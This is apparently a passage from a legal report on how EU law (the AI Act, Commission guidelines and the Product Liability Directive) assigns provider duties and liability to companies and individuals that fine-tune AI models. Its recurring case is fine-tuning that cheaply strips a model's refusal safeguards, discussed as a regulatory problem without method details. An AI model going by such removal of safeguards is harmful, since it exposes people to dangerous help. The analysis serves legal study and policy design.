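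The larger change concerns the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Originally, high-risk AI in machinery would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of sectors where only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

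According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should not, in practice, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. For the robot arm, the Machinery Regulation would set both the test of substantial modification and most of the factory's resulting duties. The omnibus did not change that test.

The AI Act defines substantial modification differently for the systems it governs, so a change can currently be substantial under one EU law but not under another. The European Parliament has called for a clear, harmonised definition that could serve as a basis for individual product laws, and for a standard procedure for applying it. It wants to prevent authorities from wrongly classifying repairers and refurbishers as manufacturers.

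## When a fine-tuner becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties that public authorities enforce, mainly through fines. Most of them fall on the provider, the party that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A fine-tuner can also become a provider, but the test depends on whether it changed a system or a model. The Act defines substantial modification for systems but addresses changes to models only briefly, in its recitals. The European Commission has added a numerical threshold for models, which nearly all fine-tuning falls below.

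### AI systems and general-purpose models

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform many different tasks and that others can build into their own products. The model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The careless company in the first case fine-tunes a model and sells a chatbot, which is an AI system.

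The company is the chatbot's provider from the start because it supplies the chatbot under its own name. Hacker and Holweg explain in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that building a model into a system does not by itself make a company the model's provider, a role with separate duties. For an ordinary chatbot, the system provider's duties are light. The company must tell users that they are dealing with AI and mark generated content as artificial, but it has no general duty to preserve the model's refusals.

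The Act's demanding duties apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems intended for particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Their providers must manage risks, arrange human oversight, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and carry out a conformity assessment before release.

### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

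Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after it goes on the market or into use. The change counts only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Unlike the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act does not require that the change make new guards or protective devices necessary. Fine-tuning that affects a system's compliance meets the compliance condition even if reloading the original weights would solve the problem.

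Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer extends the tool to internal promotions, feeds it staff records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only retrains the tool periodically on recent applications, the answer is unclear, even though accuracy may shift between demographic groups. Changes that the vendor planned for in its original assessment do not count, so vendors have a strategic reason to define that assessment broadly. Schnurr says official guidance should address fine-tuning on different data and changes to safeguards, among other changes. The Commission was still drafting its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

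Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the initial provider is no longer the provider of that specific system. The initial provider must still help the new one. The 2026 omnibus specified that this means supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the initial provider clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one.

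These rules fit the four cases badly because they compare a changed system with one that has passed a conformity assessment, and an ordinary chatbot never had such an assessment. Under Article 25, a company also becomes a provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, for instance by using a general chatbot to screen job applicants. That rule applies whether or not the model still refuses dangerous requests.

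A fine-tuner might become subject to the high-risk rules because of how it advertises its system. The law firm update *EU AI Act News* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, under which a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. But the omnibus postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Mayer Brown also reports a narrower definition of "safety component", but no change to the definition of substantial modification.

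### Recital 109 and the Commission's guidelines

Article 25 covers systems, and no article of the Act has an equivalent rule for models. Recital 97 mentions that someone may fine-tune a model into a new one. According to Recital 109, a provider's obligations after fine-tuning should be "limited to that modification or fine-tuning"; for example, the provider could add the new training data to the existing documentation. The recital does not make clear who has those obligations, or how large a change must be before they arise.

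One possible reading is that only the original provider has these obligations. Hacker and Holweg find this unconvincing, since the original provider often will not know that anyone has fine-tuned its model. They also point out that the recital refers to the obligations of the "value chain", which would be odd if only one party had any. Their main argument is that, under this reading, someone could fine-tune one of the most powerful models on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result. They therefore propose applying Article 25 to models by analogy, but accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

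Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model only if there is a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". An indicative criterion is that the fine-tuning used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

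Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, but the criteria it reports match those of July 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third figure and describes cases above it as exceptional. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The one-third threshold in numbers

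For many language models, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and a fine-tuner then trains it on another 10 million, roughly the text of a hundred books.

- **Original training:** 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
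- **Threshold:** one third of that figure, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.
- **Fine-tuning:** 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of 500,000. The parameter count is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so to reach the threshold the fine-tuner would have to use a third as many tokens as the original training, or five trillion here. Even the long attack in *Deep Ignorance*, with about 300 million tokens, would fall short by a factor of nearly 17,000 on this model.

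When a developer does not publish the number of training tokens, a fine-tuner can estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours of chip time for its larger gpt-oss model. If each chip ran at half of a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, as the Commission assumes in one of its worked examples, training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

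If a fine-tuner cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk (the most advanced models, whose effects could spread widely). Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would use about 1/8,000 of the lower threshold.

### Why a compute test misses the removal of safeguards

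The Commission based the threshold on compute because it is fairly easy to estimate and roughly tracks what a model can do, though the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy. It is a reasonable proxy for capabilities, since a model usually needs a lot of training to acquire them. But removing refusals takes very little training, because the dangerous knowledge is already in the model. Training a model on trillions of tokens in a new language could therefore put a company over the threshold even if the refusals stayed intact, while a company that removed every refusal for a few dollars could remain far below it.

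The one-third compute threshold in the guidelines is only indicative, and the underlying standard includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could therefore decide that someone who removed the refusal behavior from one of the most advanced models had become its provider, however little compute that took.

However, the European Commission justifies extra duties above the threshold partly on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. A developer can easily foresee that someone will fine-tune its model to stop it refusing requests. By the Commission's reasoning, the developer of a systemic-risk model should therefore include this danger in its own risk assessment.

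The Commission expects few fine-tuners to cross the one-third threshold now, but more to do so as modifications use more computing power. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training may have taken 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 model. A company that did post-training on that scale on someone else's model would cross the threshold, but a hobbyist removing refusals would not.

### Hacker and Holweg's compute-and-consequence test

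Hacker, a legal scholar, and Holweg, who studies operations management, propose keeping the one-third threshold but adding a second way to become a provider, called consequence scanning. It comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. If a scan shows that a modification creates major risks, the fine-tuner becomes a provider even if the modification used very little compute. Meeting either test is enough unless the fine-tuner produces extensive evidence to the contrary.

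The scan also covers changes that involve no training, such as when a company gives a model a collection of documents to search while answering. An ordinary corporate archive would usually raise no concern, but a nuclear oversight agency's files probably would. Hacker and Holweg would leave most failures of such search systems to tort law and the high-risk rules, and treat the company as a model provider only where the possible consequences were catastrophic.

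Hacker and Holweg are stricter about removed safeguards. In their view, disabling refusals by changing the weights is normally a substantial modification, because the effect on behaviour is out of proportion to the computing power used. This would cover the deliberate company but might not cover the careless one. Hacker and Holweg give well-curated industrial data as an example of training material that generally raises no major concern, but Qi and colleagues found that ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals. Hacker and Holweg recognise that small changes can have unexpected effects, and they cite emergent misalignment as a reason not to exempt small datasets automatically. Even so, the careless company's chatbot could pass a scan that examined only the training data. Giving the model the same dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning would be a better check.

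Becoming a model provider may also have less effect on safety than the name suggests. The duties to evaluate a model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, and the 70-billion-parameter model is below that level. Unless it qualified as a systemic-risk model on other grounds, its provider's duties would mainly concern documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Most of the documentation duties would not apply if the provider released the model under a genuinely free and open-source licence. A company that had deliberately removed the model's refusals might have to describe what it had done, but these duties would not require it to restore the refusals.

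### The case for a fixed threshold

With a compute threshold, a company can tell before it starts work whether it will become a provider. It can estimate how much compute a training run will use, and an authority can check the estimate afterwards. A consequence scan requires judgement about which risks are major, and competent people may disagree. A company that judges wrongly could face a fine for failing to meet duties it did not know it had.

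Williams and colleagues note that regulation can burden smaller companies disproportionately, and that fine-tuners may lack the information about the original model that they need to identify risks. The number and variety of fine-tuners would also make them hard to supervise. Williams and colleagues propose starting with guidance for fine-tuners and rules for the original developers, then adding targeted duties for fine-tuners if they can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. The European Commission similarly defends its high threshold for treating a fine-tuner as a provider as a way to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

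Hacker and Holweg accept much of this. They reject a rule that would presume every fine-tuning run to be substantial until thorough testing showed otherwise, because many small companies could not do the testing. They also acknowledge a legal argument for the Commission's approach. Lawmakers limited Article 25 to high-risk systems, which suggests they wanted the duties for general-purpose models to fall mainly on the original providers.

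The argument from certainty is strongest for a company that fine-tunes a model for an ordinary business purpose and cannot easily tell what else has changed. It is much weaker for someone who deliberately removes refusals, since that person knows what the change is meant to do without a costly study. A rule limited to deliberate removal would add little to the burden on honest small firms, but an authority would have to prove intent.

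### Who answers for a model below the threshold

The following table applies the tests to the four cases, assuming that each fine-tuner uses a small amount of data.

| Case | Provider of an AI system? | Provider of the model under the one-third criterion? | Provider of the model under Hacker and Holweg's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless company | Yes | No | Depends on the scan |
| Deliberate company | Yes | No | Normally yes |
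| Hobbyist | No, uploads only a model | No | Probably not, if the upload is not commercial |
| Private user | Probably not | No | No, supplies nothing to the market |

Whether the hobbyist is a provider depends on whether the release counts as placing on the market, which requires supply in the course of a commercial activity. A free release can be commercial, for example if a company uses it to attract customers, but an upload by a private individual with no business purpose probably isn't. The hobbyist might therefore fall outside the provider rules even under a broader test of modification.

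If the fine-tuner isn't the provider of the modified model, the original developer might be. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle this, and infers that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider. That would fit the provider's duty to keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's life. But the European Commission defines that life to include later development by the provider or on its behalf, and says that "different considerations apply" when another party modifies the model. It is therefore possible that nobody has a provider's duties for the changes.

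Leaving the duties with the developer would be difficult in practice, because the Act does not require fine-tuners below the threshold to report their changes. Orrick suggests that developers use contracts to demand reports, audit rights and reimbursement of fines. This could work for a commercial licence between two companies, but the developer of an open-weight model does not know who has downloaded it. A developer that imposes restrictive terms could also lose the exemptions for open-source models, although the Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to the public.

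A fine-tuner can become the model's provider in other ways, regardless of how much compute it uses. Orrick suggests that a company becomes the provider if it markets the modified model under its own name or trademark, and Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by analogy with the rule for high-risk systems. The guidelines do not state such a rule for fine-tuned models. A company should also count as the model's provider if the developer first supplied the model outside the EU and clearly excluded its use in the EU, but the company builds it into a system for the EU market anyway.

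All these roles concern duties under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a fine-tuner far below the threshold could still owe compensation under the directive or national law.

### A 2026 rule on circumventing safeguards

The Act now directly addresses the removal of safeguards in one narrow area. The omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), prohibits certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems intended to generate such material. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate it, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

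The deliberate company could fall under this ban if it sold an image generator for that purpose. None of the four cases involves such images, but the recitals show how lawmakers approached removable safeguards. The recitals list refusal training among the possible protections, and under them a provider should consider reasonably foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". The corrections expected of a provider after someone reports a problem also depend on how it distributes its system, including through open-source release.

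It is unclear whether fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, a provider would not have to guard against it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which suggests that it does count, but it is also quick and cheap, so it may not.

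## Which open-weight releases the Product Liability Directive covers

A developer or fine-tuner can owe compensation under the directive whatever its role under the AI Act, but only if the model is a product that someone supplied commercially, the harm is of a kind the directive lists, and the release is recent enough.

### Weights as software

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity, which left the status of software unclear. Wagner describes a long-standing workaround that treated a program as a product because it came on a disk or a USB stick. That argument stopped working once people downloaded their software. The EU's 2024 directive lists software as a product. Recital 13 gives AI systems as an example and covers software however it is supplied, including by download.

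The same recital excludes information, the content of digital files such as e-books, and "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that weights belong with these, because a weights file is a long list of numbers that does nothing until a separate program loads it. Under Recital 16, digital files as such are not products, and the directive makes an exception only for files that control manufacturing, such as a design for a 3D printer. Recital 13 also refers to AI systems, whereas the AI Act treats a model as only one part of a system.

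The case for treating weights as software is stronger. Wagner argues that the exclusion cannot apply to software distributed to the public, because all software runs on source code. He would limit it to "pure information", meaning the content people read in a file. A computer uses weights to calculate every answer, and nobody reads them for their meaning. They determine what a model does much as code determines what an ordinary program does. Recital 13 mentions that software can cause damage "through its execution", which describes a running model well.

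The dispute matters less when a company builds the weights into a chatbot. The chatbot is software either way, and the directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", so the weights' developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component. If nobody builds the weights into a commercial product, as in the hobbyist's and private user's cases, a claim against the developer depends on whether the weights are themselves a product.

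### Dangerous answers as information

The exclusion of information is a bigger obstacle to covering the model's answers. In *Krone* (2021), a case about wrong medical advice in a newspaper, the EU's Court of Justice held that information is not a product, even when it is printed in a physical newspaper. Wagner's *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026), a written opinion for the German parliament, applies the same reasoning to chatbots. He concludes that product liability law does not apply when a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice harms someone's health. He thinks this is the right result because a test for product defects is poorly suited to weighing freedom of information against the protection of individuals.

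If Wagner is right, the careless company's victim cannot recover under the directive, because the chatbot caused the harm by giving a dangerous answer. Claims in the other three cases would probably fail too, unless the model caused the harm directly rather than by advising a person who then acted.

There are good arguments against extending *Krone* this far. Wagner himself notes that the court relied on the distinction between products and services, and that the new directive has weakened this distinction by covering some digital services. In addition, a chatbot's answer is produced by running the software, whereas a newspaper prints what a person wrote. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A claimant could therefore argue that the defect is the software's failure to refuse, whatever the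 answer contained.

No court has ruled on this under the directive, which does not yet apply to any release. The objection is much weaker for an AI agent that deletes someone's files or a model that steers a robot arm, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone reading and following advice.

### When a free release is commercial

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software "developed or supplied" outside any commercial activity. The directive still covers a model that volunteers developed and a company now sells, although a literal reading of "or" would exempt it. Recitals 14 and 15 apply the directive when someone supplies the software for a price or builds it into a commercial product.

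A free release can still be commercial. Article 4(7) covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and Recital 26 gives the example of products handed out in a sponsoring campaign. Under Recital 14, software is also commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Uploading software to an open repository is not commercial in itself.

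Suppose a company publishes a model's weights for free because it expects many users to rent its cloud computers to run them. A court would probably treat the release as commercial, because it resembles a sponsoring campaign, in which a business gives something away to promote what it sells. The company could argue that neither of Recital 14's two examples applies, since it charges nothing for the download and may collect no personal data, but these are only examples. The release would be more clearly commercial if users had to register and the company used their details for marketing. It would be less clearly commercial if the company published a research model unconnected with anything it sells.

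The directive is less likely to cover a non-profit laboratory's release. Recital 14 presumes that non-profit organisations supply open-source software outside a business context, unless the particular supply is commercial. Grants and donations alone should not change this, or few non-profits would benefit. If the laboratory also sold hosted access to the same model, its free release would closely resemble the cloud company's. However, Recital 26 treats products made for a publicly funded service as having an economic character, so a laboratory that a health ministry paid to supply a model to clinics might fall within the directive.

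The hobbyist in the third case has no business purpose and charges nothing, so the directive does not cover the upload. That would change if the hobbyist sold early access to altered models or made them to order for a fee. The private user supplies nothing and does not use the model commercially, so they are not liable under the directive either.

A hosting site is liable if it lets consumers make contracts with traders, presents a product as though it came from the site or a trader under its control, and then fails to identify a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. A site that stores the hobbyist's file without arranging a sale would not meet these conditions.

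### Licences that restrict use

Many open-weight licences forbid certain uses, and a model released under one may not count as free and open-source software. Recital 14 describes such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that gives "anyone" the freedom to run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it. A licence that prohibits weapons research or excludes some companies does not give everyone that freedom. It is also unclear what counts as a model's source code. If the term includes the training code or data, many developers have not shared it.

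A court could be more lenient toward restrictions that exist only for safety. The Commission's guidance on the AI Act's open-source exemptions accepts proportionate safety restrictions, but it does not govern the directive. A developer that prohibits dangerous uses to reduce harm could therefore weaken its claim to the directive's exemption.

Losing the exemption might make little difference to a non-commercial developer. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market, and a product is placed on the market only if it is supplied commercially. Wagner therefore considers the separate exemption unnecessary, provided that the definitions are consistent. The developer would still have to prove that its supply was not commercial. The licence is largely irrelevant for a company that publishes weights to promote its paid services, since even a fully open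 licence does not exempt a commercial release.

### Exempt models inside paid products

According to Wagner, the exemption protects private open-source developers, not open-source software as a type of product. A business that sells a package containing open-source code is liable for defects in that code as well as in its own. The same file can therefore be exempt when a volunteer uploads it but covered when a company sells it.

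Recital 15 applies this to components. If the careless company built its chatbot on defective weights from the non-profit laboratory, the company would be liable for the resulting injury, but the laboratory would not, because it never placed anything on the market. The directive lets a liable business recover a share only from other businesses that are also liable, so the company could not use it against the laboratory. It would have to rely on a contract or on national law, and free downloads rarely come with a promise of reimbursement.

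If a commercial developer had released the same weights, the victim might be able to sue both the developer and the company. A victim's chance of finding a wealthy defendant to sue may therefore depend on why the developer gave the model away, which the victim can't easily discover.

A company that puts the hobbyist's altered model into a paid app also takes on this liability, while the hobbyist remains exempt. In the third case, where a stranger downloads and uses the model, the only possible defendant under the directive is the original developer, and only if it released its model commercially and that model was already defective when published.

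### The harms that count

Article 6 limits compensation to death, personal injury, and damage to certain property and data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which Recital 21 describes as certified damage that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. A person whose depression worsened after a chatbot encouraged self-harm could qualify with medical evidence, but someone merely distressed by a cruel answer could not.

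Victims can claim for damage to property they use privately or partly for work, but not to property they use exclusively for work. Wagner calls this absurd. If a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a damaged private car can claim, but the owner of a damaged commercial delivery van cannot. Damage to the defective product itself is also excluded. The directive removes the old €500 deduction for property damage, as Januschewsky (2026) explains for small Austrian software businesses in *Neue Produkthaftung*. It also no longer lets countries cap liability.

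The rule for data is stricter, because any professional use of the data rules out compensation. If a fine-tuned AI agent erased a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them, but a freelance designer could not claim for personal files that also contained client work. Wagner expects the rule to have little practical effect, because a person with a backup has lost nothing and the loss of private files is usually sentimental. The final text allows compensation for non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, only as far as national law does.

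Recital 24 excludes privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial loss, unless they come with a listed kind of damage. A job applicant rejected by a biased model has no claim under the directive, nor does someone who lost their savings to a fraudster using a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Defamation is not on the list either. The victim of a fake intimate image could claim only for a resulting medically recognised injury, and would still have to prove that a defective product caused it. The directive therefore excludes many of the most common harms from altered models, although it covers the kinds of physical injury in the four cases.

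### National tort law and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The directive leaves other national claims intact, so someone in Germany whose reputation or privacy a model has harmed can still sue under section 823 of the Civil Code, as Wagner notes. The hobbyist and the private user could face similar claims, because ordinary tort law does not require a commercial supply. But the victim would usually have to show fault, and a private individual may have little money to pay damages.

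In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new product rules to make these national claims easier to prove. It would have given victims access to evidence and created presumptions about fault and causation. According to Wagner, it would not have created new grounds for a claim. A victim of the hobbyist would still have needed a national law under which to sue, but might have found it easier to show that the hobbyist's conduct caused the harm.

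The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal. Wagner approves of the withdrawal, but others want a replacement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps it left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI product. Later that month, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that EU lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

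### Release dates and later modifications

The original text of Article 2(1) covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still applied to those placed on the market before that date. Neither would have covered a model released on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

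The date of the release, not the date of the injury, determines which rules apply. If someone is hurt in 2028 by a model that its developer placed on the EU market in 2025, the 1985 rules apply to a claim against the developer. The victim would first have to persuade a court that downloaded weights were a product under the older law, because the new directive settles that question only for newer releases.

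It is less clear whether the new rules cover new downloads of an old model, because the directive does not address this directly. A product is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU. If the product is the model as a whole, that date is when the model was first published there. If each download is a separate product, like each car from a factory, a copy downloaded in 2027 would come under the new rules even if the developer published the model in 2025. The first reading seems more natural for a single published file, especially when others pass on copies without the developer's involvement.

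A substantial modification can bring an old model under the new directive. Suppose a company removes the refusals from a model released in 2025 and starts selling the result in March 2027. If the change is substantial, Recital 39 treats the altered model as a new product. The new directive would apply to the company, and a new ten-year limit on claims would run until March 2037. The original developer's release would remain under the 1985 directive, so one injury could lead to claims under both.

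The modified model must also be supplied or put into use commercially. If the hobbyist altered the same 2025 model and uploaded it for free, the new rules would not apply to the upload. A developer's own updates restart the ten-year limit only if they amount to a substantial modification.

### National laws in December 2026

A directive takes effect through national legislation, and EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to pass it. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from less than four months before the deadline, found that only three of the 27 had finished. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July 2026. Twelve countries had published or prepared drafts, seven had taken earlier steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

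Germany has since adopted legislation too. The Bundestag, its parliament, scheduled a vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the Bundestag passed the law that month and that it applies from 9 December. This brought the total to at least four countries by early December. Slovakia and the Netherlands were close to adoption at the time of Reed Smith's survey. Austria was late. Januschewsky found on 4 December that its government had consulted on a draft but had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

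The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill the German government introduced in February, rearranges the directive's rules without changing much. It puts the open-source exemption into the definition of a product, so non-commercial open-source software does not count as one. It also states that the maker of an exempt component is not liable when a manufacturer builds that component into something else, a rule that appears only in a recital of the directive. Wagner told the Bundestag that complaints about the burden on business came too late, because Germany had to implement the directive and could not correct it.

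Countries can still differ on some points. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Germany's draft allows compensation for pain and suffering under its general civil law. The Dutch draft does not expressly require psychological harm to be medically recognised. Germany also keeps the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

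A victim in a country that has not passed a law implementing the directive cannot rely on it directly against a private company, because a directive binds governments. The victim would have to sue under existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. Where that law still covers only movable items and electricity, the parties could again dispute whether software is a product, even for a model released after the deadline.

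## The directive's test for a substantial modification

Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially can be liable under the directive as if they had manufactured it. A fine-tuner whose change is not substantial may owe nothing under the directive to someone harmed by the model. Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification mainly by referring to other laws, and it is unclear which of them applies to a language model.

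### How Article 4(18) works

The European Union directive's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes to a product that is already on the market or in commercial use. If a non-profit laboratory released a model's weights outside any commercial activity, a company that fine-tuned them and sold the result would be the first to market a product, so it would be an ordinary manufacturer rather than a modifier.

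For a product already on the market, a court starts with EU and national rules on product safety. A change that is substantial under the relevant rules is also substantial under the directive. The machinery definition is one example of a test that applies in this way.

If the relevant rules set no threshold, the court uses the directive's own test, under which a change is substantial only if it meets two conditions. First, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer must not have foreseen this in its initial risk assessment. Second, the change must alter the nature of a hazard, create a new hazard or increase the level of risk.

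Removing a model's refusals easily meets the risk condition, because people are then more likely to get dangerous help from it. The function condition is harder to meet. A general-purpose chat model without refusals is still a general-purpose chat model, so its purpose and type may not have changed. A claimant would have to argue that refusing dangerous requests was part of the model's original performance, since the developer deliberately trained it to refuse. The fine-tuner could answer that performance means how well a product does its job, and that the risk condition covers safety separately.

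This answer would help the deliberate company more than the careless one. The careless company trained the model to be better at customer service, which changes its performance by any definition. Article 4(18) does not require the change in performance to cause the extra risk, as long as the same modification produced both. The careless company would instead have to argue that the developer had foreseen that businesses would specialise the model.

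### The different wording of Recital 39

Recital 39 describes the fallback test differently. It lists three kinds of change: to the product's original intended functions, to its compliance with safety requirements, and to its risk profile. The recital joins these with "or", so any one would be enough, whereas the article joins its conditions with "and". The recital also doesn't mention whether the manufacturer foresaw the change. Under the recital's wording, removing a model's refusals is a substantial modification because of the change in risk profile alone.

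Where the recital and the article conflict, a court must follow the article. The recital can still help interpret an ambiguous word, and "performance" is ambiguous. A court that wanted to treat refusals as part of a model's performance could cite the recital as evidence that lawmakers meant to cover changes in risk. But the article explicitly requires that the change be unforeseen, so it would be much harder to use the recital to ignore that requirement.

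### Which safety law covers a language model

The most likely source of a borrowed test is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation. It covers consumer products to the extent that no more specific EU safety law does, and Recital 39 of the directive refers to it. Under Article 13(3) of the regulation, a physical or digital modification is substantial if it affects the product's safety and meets three further criteria:

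- The initial risk assessment did not foresee the way in which the product changed.
- The change altered the nature of the hazard, created a new hazard or increased the level of risk.
- Consumers did not make the change themselves, or have someone make it on their behalf, for their own use.

This test has no function condition, so nobody would need to decide whether refusals are part of a model's performance.

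The regulation defines a product as "any item" that is meant for consumers or that they are likely to use. Hacker and Holweg point out that, unlike the directive, the regulation does not expressly mention software, so one could argue that it covers only software built into physical goods. The European Commission takes the opposite view in its *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), which give chatbots as an example of a product and state that the regulation covers the safety risks of low-risk AI products. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they support applying Article 13(3) to an ordinary chatbot.

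Weights supplied on their own are a less certain case. Consumers would probably use a small model that runs on a laptop with free software, but they are much less likely to use one that needs a rack of specialised processors. The regulation does not apply to a product that only businesses would use.

The AI Act could also prevent Article 13(3) from applying. Article 13(3) is one of the regulation's rules on who counts as a manufacturer, and those rules do not apply to products that are subject to specific requirements under the EU's harmonised product laws. High-risk AI systems are probably such products, and the AI Act has its own definition of substantial modification for them. An ordinary chatbot is a less clear case, because the AI Act imposes only light duties on its provider. If those duties count as specific requirements, Article 13(3) does not apply to the chatbot, and a court would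 probably have to use the directive's fallback test.

The Commission's separate guidelines on general-purpose models are probably not among the product safety rules that Article 4(18) refers to, because they are non-binding and explain duties under the AI Act. A fine-tuner would still have a reason to cite them, since nearly all fine-tuning falls below their one-third compute threshold.

For specialised products, whether a modification is substantial may depend on sector-specific law. Ampovska examines when a hospital or doctor who interacts with a medical device containing AI changes from its user to its manufacturer under the directive.

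The tests differ in ways that could decide a case.

| Test | Must the change be unforeseen? | Is a change in function needed? | Is a change in risk needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation, Article 13(3) | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 3(23) | Yes | No, if the change affects compliance | No, if the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
| Directive, fallback test in Article 4(18) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
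| Directive, Recital 39 | Not mentioned | No, but enough alone | No, but enough alone |

Because the directive takes its test from other laws, lawmakers can change who is liable without amending the directive. The harmonised definition that the European Parliament wants could have this effect. The European Commission (2026) expected to propose a European Product Act in the third quarter of 2026. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the plan combines reviews of the EU's rules on standards, its rules on market surveillance and its general framework for product laws. The reviews do not cover the General Product Safety Regulation, but a general definition in the new act could still influence how courts read Article 13(3) of that regulation.

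### Matching providers with manufacturers

Hacker and Holweg propose using one definition for both regulation and liability. They argue that the AI Act, as the more specific law, takes priority over the General Product Safety Regulation where the two overlap, so its definition should also apply under the directive. Anyone who became a new provider by substantially modifying an AI system or model would then automatically be a new manufacturer, if they also met the directive's other conditions, such as commercial supply. Companies would have to analyse a change only once, and the result would not depend on whether the AI was inside a consumer product.

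The legal basis for this match is strongest for high-risk systems. The AI Act's definition relies on an earlier conformity assessment, which ordinary chatbots don't undergo. Hacker and Holweg extend the definition to general-purpose models by analogy, but a court might reject that step. It might still match manufacturers with providers but use the Commission's compute threshold, in which case almost no fine-tuner would be a manufacturer. The proposal therefore helps victims only if courts also accept Hacker and Holweg's broader test for becoming a provider.

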